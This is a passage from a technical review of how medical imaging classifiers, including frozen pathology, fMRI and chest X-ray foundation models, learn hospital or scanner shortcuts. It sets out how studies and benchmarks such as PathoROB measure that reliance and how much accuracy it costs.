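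Murali and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the real one. This fits their images, in which the bottom half always determined the correct answer. Medical scans often leave the diagnosis uncertain, and then a source signal can improve predictions on the training data even if it is harder to learn than the disease itself. Hermann and colleagues note that some reliance on a shortcut can be statistically optimal for a given dataset. The ECG experiments described later also suggest that bias arises only when the outcome is hard to predict from the recording.

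In the brain scans Rahbar studied, the source was much easier to detect than the disease, especially at the encoders' last stage, which people reuse most often. On ABIDE-I, that stage had the most site information and the least clinical information. It explained only 2 to 13% of the variation in age, compared with 36 to 43% at the middle stage.

Making a source cue harder to detect can reduce its use. When Juodelyte and colleagues added barely visible noise to the images of only one class, networks relied on it heavily in most cases. When both classes had noise and only the amount differed, performance fell less after the association was reversed. The first two conditions also affect each other. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes easier for a network to learn as its correlation with the label rises.

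### Training that does not penalise the shortcut

In a confounded dataset, most patients at one hospital are sick and most at the other are healthy. A classifier that predicts disease from the hospital alone is wrong only for the exceptions, who are the healthy patients at the first hospital and the sick patients at the second. If there are no exceptions, this classifier fits the training data perfectly. A small number of exceptions is not always enough to make a classifier learn the disease.

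*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a classifier can rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. The experiment used logistic regression, which users commonly fit to frozen embeddings. Each of the 1,000 training examples was a list of 300 numbers. The first was +1 or −1 and always matched the true label, so a classifier that used only this number would have been right every time. The second was +10 or −10 and matched the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The trained classifier got every training example right, but fewer than 40% of the test examples, where the second number matched the label only 10% of the time.

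The classifier favours the shortcut because a weight of 0.1 on the large number changes the output as much as a weight of 1 on the small one. When a linear classifier can fit every training example, this kind of training converges towards the smallest overall weights that fit them all by a given margin. A small weight on the shortcut fits the 900 or so examples that follow the pattern, and the classifier can then memorise the hundred exceptions by combining the noise numbers. Memorising them doesn't help with new examples. The classifier was right on about 90% of new examples that followed the shortcut and about 30% of those that didn't. Penalising large weights, a standard precaution, did not prevent the problem.

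Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found linear classifiers relatively unbiased. They generated their data from only two features, without the hundreds of noise dimensions that a classifier could use to memorise exceptions, and this probably explains much of the difference. A dataset of a few hundred patients, each with an embedding of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, looks more like the data of Puli and colleagues. A linear classifier on a frozen encoder can therefore still learn shortcuts.

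The usual check on held-out patients doesn't penalise the shortcut either, as the two-hospital example showed. When Juodelyte and colleagues strengthened the correlation between the shortcut and the disease in chest X-ray experiments, performance even rose on held-out images with the same correlation. A developer who picks the model with the best validation score may therefore pick the one that relies most on the source.

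Longer training does not reliably stop a model from using the source instead of the disease. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that networks keep spurious features in their representations even after learning the real ones well, and that the last layer's weights on the spurious features remain stable, especially when the correlation is strong.

### Site and diagnosis in two brain models

*Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* shows the effect of these conditions in resting-state fMRI, which scans people while they perform no task. The researchers froze BrainLM and SwiFT, the two fMRI models described earlier, and computed one embedding per person. They reduced each embedding to 20 numbers, keeping the directions in which people differed most, and trained simple classifiers on these numbers to predict the site or the diagnosis. For comparison, they did the same with handcrafted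 connectivity features, the correlations in activity between each pair of 424 brain regions.

The data came from three collections: FBIRN (schizophrenia, seven sites), ADHD-200 (nine sites, counting three groups from Peking University separately) and ABIDE I (autism, 17 sites). The table gives the accuracy of one linear method, linear discriminant analysis. The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common diagnostic group, calculated from the numbers of patients and controls.

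| Dataset | Features | Site | Diagnosis | Always guessing the commoner group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBIRN | BrainLM | 57% | 48% | 51% |
| FBIRN | SwiFT | 49% | 65% | 51% |
| FBIRN | Connectivity | 32% | 72% | 51% |
| ADHD-200 | BrainLM | 94% | 67% | 64% |
| ADHD-200 | SwiFT | 89% | 71% | 64% |
| ADHD-200 | Connectivity | 70% | 66% | 64% |
| ABIDE I | BrainLM | 71% | 53% | 52% |
| ABIDE I | SwiFT | 88% | 48% | 52% |
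| ABIDE I | Connectivity | 61% | 65% | 52% |

BrainLM's 67% accuracy for diagnosis on ADHD-200 could come from recognising sites. Two of the nine sites, with 148 people between them, supplied no patients. A classifier that identified each person's site and answered with the more common diagnosis there would also be right about 67% of the time, without any information about ADHD. In FBIRN and ABIDE I, the share of patients does not differ significantly between sites, so knowing the site helps little, and BrainLM's accuracy for diagnosis is close to chance in both. We would expect this pattern if BrainLM's small advantage on ADHD-200 came from the sites, but it doesn't prove this, because the three collections also concern different disorders.

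Site is harder to predict from the handcrafted features, which were better for diagnosis in FBIRN and ABIDE I but not in ADHD-200. Another statistic compares the differences between groups with the differences within them. For BrainLM on FBIRN, it was 717 for site and 0.15 for diagnosis; for connectivity, it was 1.7 for site and 12.5 for diagnosis. These results describe the most prominent directions of the embeddings. If site accounts for most of the variation between people, reducing the embedding to 20 numbers may discard weaker information about the disorder that a classifier could have used.

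The researchers then used SwiFT embeddings to predict diagnosis at just two ADHD-200 sites, KKI and the first Peking group. Accuracy was 77% within the Peking group, 72% within KKI and 61% when they pooled the two. When they kept only the healthy controls from Peking and only the patients from KKI, accuracy rose to 100%. It was also 100% when they swapped the groups, keeping only the patients from Peking and only the controls from KKI.

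The difference between sites was enough to explain the perfect score, because the classifier also scored 100% when it had to name the site of healthy controls. A perfect marker of ADHD would also have worked within each site, but there the scores were hardly better than calling everyone healthy, since about 72% of the Peking group and 73% of the KKI group are controls. In the swap, scans from KKI counted as ADHD in one arrangement and as healthy in the other. A held-out test drawn from the same arrangement can't show whether the classifier is detecting ADHD or the site, and the score improves the more completely site and diagnosis coincide, so a perfect score on its own could be mistaken for a breakthrough in diagnosis.

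The fall to 61% after pooling is weaker evidence. Judging from the percentages, each site had only about 25 test patients and controls, so a few people could shift the result considerably. With BrainLM, the pooled accuracy of 71% was between the separate sites' 77% and 60%. The researchers also did not test the perfectly confounded classifier on the people they had left out, such as the healthy controls from KKI. It would presumably have classified most of those controls as patients.

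### Testing for use

One way to test whether a classifier uses the source is to vary the correlation between source and diagnosis in the training set while keeping the test set fixed. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* with six frozen pathology models and four collections of tissue slides, each from two centres. They built equally sized training sets with a Cramér's V of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and tested every classifier on slides in which centre and diagnosis were independent. They averaged the results over ten random training sets at each level.

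Balanced accuracy fell as V rose, across models and datasets. The test slides stayed the same, so the change in training sets must have caused the fall. Most of it probably comes from the classifier using the centre, but at V = 1 the training set also lacks, for example, tumours from the second centre, and this lack of variety may itself lower accuracy.

Carretero and colleagues summarise each series by the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. A classifier that stays at 90% scores 90, while one that falls linearly from 90% to 50% scores 70. The models' average scores over the four collections ranged from 67 to 85, using the same method of combining patches into a slide-level prediction. The score depends on both overall accuracy and robustness, so a low value can also mean the task was hard from the start. KEEP, one of the two models whose embeddings were least dominated by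 the centre, scored 86 on one breast cancer collection but only 55 on another.

A harsher method is to reverse the correlation at test time. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks on chest X-rays of which 95% showed either a man with pleural effusion or a woman without it. They then compared three test sets:

- On the original test set, the AUROC for effusion was 0.79.
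- On a balanced set, in which sex and effusion were unrelated, it was also 0.79.
- On an inverted set, in which 95% of the images had the combinations that were rare in training, it fell to 0.46.

The first two results did not reveal a problem. A second experiment used a faint artificial filter on retinal scans to simulate differences in image acquisition. The AUROC for drusen, deposits under the retina, was 0.99 on unfiltered images, 0.92 on the balanced set and 0.74 on the inverted one. Sex was harder to detect than the filter but reduced performance more, probably because effusion was also harder to detect than drusen.

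Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the correlation. Methods for reducing shortcuts helped in the X-ray task once 70 to 85% of the patients with one value of the confounder had the condition, but in the retinal task they helped only at around 90% or more. So there is no single level of correlation below which a dataset is safe. A complete reversal of the correlation is unlikely in practice, so the score under reversal shows how much a model relies on the confounder but doesn't predict its performance at a real hospital.

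Researchers who cannot retrain the model can evaluate it separately within each source. As in the two-hospital example, a high AUROC across the pool and a much lower one within each hospital suggest that much of the pooled performance came from differences between hospitals. However, a good AUROC within each hospital does not rule out a shortcut. A classifier that adds a fixed amount to the score of every patient at one hospital leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUROC there, unchanged, but it will give too many of those patients a positive diagnosis. Comparing false alarm rates between hospitals can reveal this.

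The method also needs both sick and healthy patients at every source, and "source" must be defined narrowly enough. In ADHD-200, the third Peking group's embeddings were distinct from those of the other two, although all three groups were scanned with the same scanner model and settings. Scoring all three as a single Peking source would have missed that difference.

A model's errors can also show whether it uses the source. When a classifier that labels a patch by its nearest neighbours makes a mistake, researchers can check which centres the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre made no difference, these neighbours would be spread across centres at random. In pathology, de Jong and colleagues found that they came disproportionately from the patch's own centre.

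Brown and colleagues gave the network a second task, predicting age, and adjusted the training to vary how much information about age its features held. If a shortcut causes unequal performance, removing that information should reduce the inequality. With the biased X-ray data, inequality did tend to fall as the error in predicting age rose (rank correlation −0.67). With the balanced data, there was no significant relationship between the two.

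Their skin-disease model shows that a model can encode an attribute correlated with the label, and perform unequally across it, for reasons other than a shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model's features contained a lot of information about age, and its performance on acne varied by up to 53% per decade of age. But changing the amount of age information had no systematic effect on that inequality.

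### When the source is legitimate evidence

Some differences between sources are clinically real. A specialist hospital sees more serious disease than a screening clinic because doctors refer difficult cases to it, so a patient with an ambiguous scan is more likely to be ill at the hospital. A correct estimate of that patient's risk therefore includes the share of sick patients at the source, which is the second term in Bayes' rule. A classifier that ignored this share would be less accurate at both the hospital and the clinic.

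Brown and colleagues make the same point about personal attributes. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so hiding such information may make the model perform worse. They therefore count an attribute's influence as a shortcut only if it makes performance less equal across groups without considerably improving it. But age and sex differ from source because the link between sex and breast cancer, for example, is largely biological and holds at other hospitals, whereas the link between a scanner and a disease depends on which patients were sent to that scanner.

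Using the source can be justified when the hospitals really do differ in case mix, the classifier will serve those same hospitals, and someone checks that their patients have not changed. It is not justified when source and disease are correlated only because researchers took their patients from one collection and their healthy controls from another, as in the ADHD experiment. It also fails when a hospital changes its referrals or buys a new scanner, and when the classifier moves to a hospital outside its training data, such as hospital C in the earlier example.

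Even legitimate information about case mix is safer as a separate, visible input. If a classifier has correctly learned the odds of disease at hospital A, its answer can be converted for hospital C:

odds at C = odds given by the classifier × (overall odds at C / overall odds at A)

This assumes that the disease looks the same at both hospitals and that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The hospital can then update the figure when its patients change, which it cannot easily do if the figure is encoded in the weights of an image classifier. Doctors also need to know whether a score already includes the case mix. If it does, a specialist who knows that most referred patients are ill, and who reads the score as evidence from the scan alone, would count the high rate of illness twice.

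## What has been found in tissue slides?

Tissue slides are well suited to studying source shortcuts because public archives record which centre supplied each slide, and a single slide yields thousands of patches. In the studies below, a simple classifier could identify the medical centre from the embeddings of every pathology foundation model tested. The models differ much more in how strongly the centre shapes the embedding space, and in how much accuracy a diagnostic classifier loses when centre and diagnosis are correlated.

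### How a laboratory marks its slides

Before scanning a piece of tissue, a laboratory freezes it or fixes it in formalin and embeds it in paraffin, then cuts it into sections a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and stains them. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) describes the traces that preparation and scanning leave in the image. Freezing and formalin produce different artefacts. The two standard dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, vary in colour and intensity with the recipe and the staining time. Scanners differ in calibration, resolution and magnification, and image compression can add further artefacts.

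Some of these differences are visible to the naked eye. In Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals, patches from Utrecht are markedly more purple than those from Nijmegen.

### Site signatures in the TCGA archive

Before pathology foundation models were common, Howard and colleagues trained an ordinary image network to identify which hospital had submitted a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), the tumour archive on which Google later trained Path Foundation. The network's average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancers. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the result. Stain normalisation, which recolours slides to a common standard, lowered the image network's AUROC but left it above 0.85 for every cancer.

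The patients also differed between hospitals. For example, only two of the larger contributors of breast cancer slides had submitted mostly patients whose disease progressed within three years. A network that recognises those two hospitals can predict progression without any information about the tumour. To measure the effect, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 clinical and genetic features, once with a split where slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and test sets, and once with each hospital's slides kept in one set. Keeping each hospital's slides in one set lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, and the networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 features they had predicted with mixed hospitals. Shortcuts probably caused part of this loss, but networks also do worse on slides that look different from their training slides.

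*Biased data, biased AI* (2023) reports a related result for 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network pretrained on non-medical images identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network with the same architecture, trained to recognise cancer types on TCGA slides, identified it with over 86% accuracy, even though the training labels named only the cancer.

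### Ten models and five centres

In January 2025, de Jong and colleagues tested whether foundation models had overcome the problem. They used 2,000 TCGA patches from 200 slides, covering the five cancer types and five centres described earlier. The table shows the robustness index of six models on its older scale, where a value above 1 means that biology dominates. It also shows how accurately logistic regression, a linear classifier, identified the centre and the cancer type.

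| Model | Robustness index | Centre | Cancer type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virchow2 | 1.20 | 0.957 | 0.786 |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.932 | 0.727 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.960 | 0.754 |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.956 | 0.713 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.987 | 0.829 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.993 | 0.830 |

A linear classifier identifies the centre about equally well from Virchow2 and UNI embeddings, although the two models' indices are far apart. Virchow2's embeddings still encode the centre, but the centre has less influence on which patches lie close together than it does in UNI's.

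Phikon-v2 was the best of the ten models at predicting both the centre and the cancer type. De Jong and colleagues ask whether its accuracy on cancer type depends on its ability to identify the centre. This is possible because not every centre supplied every cancer. All the liver slides, for instance, came from three of the five centres. The pretraining data for both Phikon models also included TCGA slides, which may have helped them with both tasks.

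To find out whether the centre caused diagnostic errors, de Jong and colleagues traced the neighbours that led a nearest-neighbour classifier to wrong labels. If it labels a breast cancer patch from centre A as colon cancer, for example, these neighbours are colon patches. All five centres supplied breast and colon slides in equal numbers, so about a fifth of these colon patches would come from A if the centre made no difference. De Jong and colleagues call wrong-class neighbours from the same centre as the classified patch "same-center confounders". For Phikon-v2, these confounders made up over 95% of the closest wrong-class neighbours, and every model had more of them than expected by chance.

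These errors occurred even though centre and cancer type were uncorrelated in this part of the data. A linear classifier trained on balanced data can learn to give the centre little weight, but a nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights to adjust, so it makes centre-related errors whenever the centre dominates the distances. Searching an archive for similar cases and clustering slides have the same problem. De Jong and colleagues also found that logistic regression tended to fail on the same patches, which suggests that the centre affects it too. This evidence is weaker because an ambiguous patch is hard for any classifier.

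### When hospital and diagnosis coincide

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, had already tested what happens to linear classifiers when the hospital does predict the diagnosis. "Batch effects" are systematic technical differences between groups of samples. They took nine pathology models and trained classifiers to tell tumour patches from normal ones in the Camelyon slides. Each training set had 30,000 patches, half of them tumour, but the share from each hospital varied:

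| Training set | Nijmegen patches showing tumour | Utrecht patches showing tumour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

The test set stayed the same and had the opposite pattern, with normal patches from Nijmegen and tumour patches from Utrecht. Accuracy was above 90% after training on the first set and had clearly fallen by the third. After the fourth, it was below the 50% expected by chance, and under 20% for some models. A classifier scores this badly only if it mostly bases its answers on the hospital.

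The fourth training set is an extreme case because it contained no exceptions to the shortcut. The third is more informative because performance still suffered even though 5,000 of its patches contradicted the shortcut. However, the 10,000 test patches came from only four slides, so the exact percentages could change considerably with other slides.

Newer models such as Virchow and UNI held up slightly better than older ones on the second and third sets, although a linear probe generally identified the hospital more accurately from the newer models. Kömen and colleagues also measured distances from a single tumour patch to other patches. Within its own slide, tumour and normal patches were well separated. In other slides, tumour patches from the other hospital could be as far from it as normal patches from its own hospital.

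Members of both groups then built the public PathoROB benchmark and published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Its roughly 100,000 patches include lymph nodes, several TCGA cancers and tissue from the oesophagus. Its four datasets are balanced so that differences between centres are unrelated to the class. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the benchmark's creators work, all 20 foundation models in the study had robustness deficits, and linear probes recovered the centre with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier had associated with healthy tissue. A shortcut like this could harm a patient, but we can't tell from one example how often that would happen.

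PathoROB also measures how much accuracy falls as centre and label become correlated. Like Carretero and colleagues, it raises Cramér's V between the two from 0 to 1 in the training set. Grisi and colleagues repeated this procedure with their own panel of 20 patch encoders and expressed each loss as a share of the accuracy above chance. In a two-class task, where chance is 50%, a fall from 95% to 79% is therefore a loss of about a third, while a fall from 60% to 50% is a loss of 100%.

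Encoders with a higher robustness index lost less performance. Across the three datasets, the rank correlation between the index and the share of performance retained was 0.86 to 0.92 when the test patches came from the training centres, and 0.65 to 0.84 when they came from other centres. The index therefore predicts well how much a classifier will use a shortcut. It predicts performance at new centres somewhat less well, which also depends on how their slides differ from the training slides.

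Grisi and colleagues extended the test to four models that turn a whole slide into one embedding. The first column of results covers 1,000 prostate biopsies from a Dutch and a Swedish centre, and the second covers biopsies from a third collection. The figures are changes in above-chance accuracy, averaged over the whole range of V.

| Whole-slide model | Training centres | New collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
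| MOOZY | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| PRISM | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| TITAN | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −24.5% | −10.7% |

Prov-GigaPath's balanced accuracy on the new collection was only 55% before any correlation was introduced. Its classifier was already close to guessing, so its smaller loss there is not a sign of robustness.

### Which models do better

BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more diverse data did best in PathoROB, along with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness across PathoROB's 20 models, whose scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

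Both patterns have plausible explanations. A network trained on the same kind of tissue under many stains and scanners has more chance to learn what stays constant. Text can help because captions usually describe the tissue and not the shade of the stain, so matching images to captions rewards biological features. But individual models don't follow these patterns reliably, as a selection of Grisi and colleagues' results shows. The values use PathoROB's index, where 0.5 means that biology and medical centre have equal influence.

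| Model | Pretraining slides | Lymph nodes | Four TCGA cancers | Oesophagus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenBio-PathFM | about 177,000 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| CONCH (with text) | 21,400 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| MUSK (with text) | about 33,000 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
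| Phikon-v2 | about 58,000 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| DINOv2-B (ordinary photographs) | none | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

Hibou-L was trained on over a million slides and has one of the lowest scores on every dataset, while CONCH did well with about 21,000 slides. MUSK scored poorly on the lymph nodes even though its training included text. On the same dataset, DINOv2-B, which was pretrained without any slides, outscored 12 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it was also the worst at telling tumour from normal tissue. The lymph-node scores deserve some caution because they are based on a minority of the patches.

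Larger models are not always more robust either. H0-mini, which has 86 million weights, was trained to imitate the 1.1-billion-weight H-optimus-0 but scored higher than it on all three datasets. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides on different scanners, in which neither model size nor the amount of pretraining reliably predicted robustness. The AUROC stayed largely stable across scanners, but calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, shifted, so a fixed threshold could produce more false alarms on one scanner than on another.

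Developers now report PathoROB scores when they release models. *Atlas 2* (Alber, Milbich and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two billion weights, trained on 5.5 million slides from Berlin, Munich and the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Its index was 0.94 on the lymph nodes, against 0.80 for Virchow2 in the same evaluation, 0.88 against 0.82 on TCGA, and 0.96 against 0.95 on the oesophagus. The largest gain was on the lymph nodes, where most earlier models had done badly. Atlas 2 also led on Plismbench, which tests whether a model gives the same tissue similar embeddings across stains and scanners. It scored 64.5 out of 100, against 52.2 for the next best model tested.

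These are the developer's own results, and several of the people who built Atlas 2 also created PathoROB, but the evaluation code and data are public. The results don't show which change helped, because Atlas 2 differs from its predecessors in size, data and training method. Atlas 2 also had the best average results on the report's tissue and molecular tasks, so a high score on the index is compatible with good predictions. Other groups have raised the scores of existing models by fine-tuning them or by correcting the embeddings they produce.

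### One tumour in thirty laboratories

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of sarcomas, which are a rare group of cancers. They chose one case of each of 14 types of sarcoma and similar-looking tumour, and cut adjacent sections from a single block of tissue per case. They sent each of 30 British hospital laboratories one unstained section per case to stain by its usual methods. The team then scanned every slide on three machines at the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital, producing up to 90 images of each tumour.

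Chai and colleagues then drew two-dimensional maps of the embeddings from UNI-v2, a patch model, and TITAN, one of the whole-slide models above. In both maps, the slides grouped by diagnosis but not by laboratory. Each diagnosis in UNI-v2's map also split into three smaller groups, one per scanner, while TITAN's map showed little separation by scanner. Chai and colleagues conclude that the models prioritise biology.

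This seems to contradict Grisi and colleagues, in whose test TITAN's embeddings were organised more by centre than by diagnosis. The design of the two studies explains much of the difference:

- All the sections of a tumour came from one block, prepared and cut in one place. The laboratories could differ only in staining, whereas slides from different hospitals also differ in fixation, embedding, cutting and patients.
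- Each diagnosis was represented by a single patient. Adjacent sections of one tumour look almost the same, so a model could group them by recognising that piece of tissue, without any general concept of the disease.
- A two-dimensional map shows only the most prominent structure. A linear probe might still have identified the laboratory.

The experiment is good evidence that staining differences alone need not dominate an embedding. It is weaker evidence about how a model compares two patients with the same disease at different hospitals, which PathoROB tests.

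Chai and colleagues also tested classifiers on other patients. They trained the classifiers on slides stained and scanned at the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital, then compared their accuracy on new slides from that hospital with their accuracy on 813 slides, most of them stained in other hospitals but scanned on the same type of machine. The table gives the average accuracy over the 14 diagnoses. For comparison, it includes ResNet50, an older type of network that was not pretrained on slides.

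| Model | Same hospital | Many hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TITAN | 93% | 87% |
| Virchow | 92% | 86% |
| UNI-v2 | 94% | 84% |
| PRISM | 88% | 81% |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91% | 74% |
| Path Foundation | 91% | 74% |
| ResNet50 | 82% | 47% |

A source shortcut cannot have caused these losses. All the training slides came from one laboratory and one type of scanner, so the classifiers could not have learned to associate a source with a diagnosis. They may have done worse because the new slides looked unfamiliar or because the cases were harder. Adding 121 slides from the multi-hospital collection to the training set significantly improved UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5 and Path Foundation, which suggests that unfamiliar appearance was part of the problem. The added slides made no significant difference for the three models with the smallest losses.

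In a further experiment, the team trained classifiers on each of the three scanners' images of the same slides, then tested them all on images from one scanner. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow and PRISM lost accuracy when the scanner changed. Diagnostic accuracy stayed consistent with TITAN and UNI-v2, even though the map of UNI-v2's embeddings had clearly separated the scanners.

### Features tied to a single slide

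Even slides from the same hospital can be told apart. Ebbert and Della Corte divided nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient at Radboud in Nijmegen, into 2,770 patches. Classifiers using features from seven pathology models identified a patch's slide with 81 to 90% accuracy, against 11% by chance. Between 55 and 64% of a patch's 50 nearest neighbours in feature space came from its own slide.

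The next experiment tested whether the embeddings could be used to grade cancer. Pathologists assign prostate tumours a Gleason pattern based on the shape of the glands, and the distinction between patterns 3 and 4 can determine whether a patient needs treatment or only monitoring. When the training and test patches came from the same slide, a nearest-neighbour classifier was right 72 to 80% of the time. When the test slide was not in the training set, accuracy fell to between 47 and 60%, even though the classifier had eight slides to learn from instead of one.

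Slide signatures explain only part of the gap, which ranged from 20 to 27 points. Some slides consist mostly of one pattern, so always answering with a slide's own most common pattern would be right about 55% of the time, judging from the patch counts. Always answering "pattern 4", the most common overall, would be right about 46% of the time. The different mix of patterns could therefore account for roughly nine points of the gap. On a new slide, the weakest models did hardly better than the 46% that a classifier could reach without using the image.

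The signature may be biological rather than technical. Each slide came from a different patient, and tumours differ in their surrounding tissue and in how many immune cells they contain. The source slide was easiest to identify from the features of HistoEncoder, the only model trained specifically on prostate tissue, which was also the best at grading new slides. HistoEncoder may represent prostate tissue in more detail than the other models, including details specific to individual patients.

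The signature is another reason to keep training and test patients separate, whether it comes from the stain or the patient. Ebbert and Della Corte cite an earlier study in which putting one patient's patches in both sets inflated performance estimates by up to 41%. Separating the sets by slide is not enough, because slides from one patient can still end up in both. Patients usually have several slides from a prostate biopsy, where doctors commonly take 10 to 12 samples.

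## What has been found in chest X-rays and mammograms?

The best-known early cases of source shortcuts in medicine come from networks that researchers had fully retrained to diagnose chest X-rays. More recent work on chest X-rays and mammograms also covers frozen foundation models. The source is easy to identify in both kinds of image, and classifiers usually lose accuracy on new datasets, but only a few experiments show that the classifiers used the source.

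### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together. They kept X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network for testing. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that read Mount Sinai's reports also counted pneumonia when a radiologist had raised it only as a possibility, so part of the difference came from labelling.

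The table gives each network's AUROC for pneumonia on images it had not seen in training.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals barely changed the AUROC within either one, but the AUROC on the pooled test set rose to 0.931. As in the two-hospital example, ranking one hospital's cases above the other's is enough for a high pooled score, because, judging from the prevalences, nearly three quarters of the pairs have a sick case from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. Zech and colleagues checked this with a rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate, and its AUROC was 0.861.

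The jointly trained network did no worse at Indiana than within either training hospital, and it scored higher there than the two single-hospital networks. The 0.931 was misleading, so the fall to 0.815 doesn't mean that the network read X-rays worse at Indiana. The 0.815 is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885), because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

Another network, trained to name the hospital system, was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right were a strong clue, but covering them would not have hidden the source. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

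Even a single hospital can contain several sources. A network made no errors in identifying whether 6,254 portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed, which Zech and colleagues noticed only when they inspected the images manually. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a classifier trained only at Mount Sinai could have used the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

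To test whether the networks exploited differences in prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Overall prevalence was always 5%, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
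| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks seemed to perform on new patients from the same two hospitals. This is strong evidence that the networks used the source hospital in their predictions. There is weaker evidence that this harmed performance elsewhere. The Indiana scores fell as the imbalance grew, but their confidence intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and 0.552 to 0.730 for the last one).

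Zech and colleagues also describe a shortcut that testing at another hospital would not reveal. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many NIH X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube. A network that detects tubes could do well at any hospital that treats patients the same way, but it would miss collapsed lungs in new emergency department patients, who don't have a tube yet.

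### COVID-19 datasets with separate sources for sick and healthy

When COVID-19 appeared, researchers had few X-rays of patients with the disease and very large archives of older X-rays without it. Many trained detectors on a combination of the two. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this near worst-case confounding, because all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another. A network can therefore fit the training data perfectly just by identifying each image's source.

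To see what such detectors learn, they rebuilt one. The positive images were 408 X-rays from an online repository of figures from scientific papers and other websites, and the negative images came from the NIH archive. The networks performed very well on held-out images from these two sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows that publishers had added to figures, and the edges of the image. Such maps only suggest what a network uses, so the team also edited the images. They swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about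 a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size 1,000 times showed that changes this large were very unlikely to come from the editing itself. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

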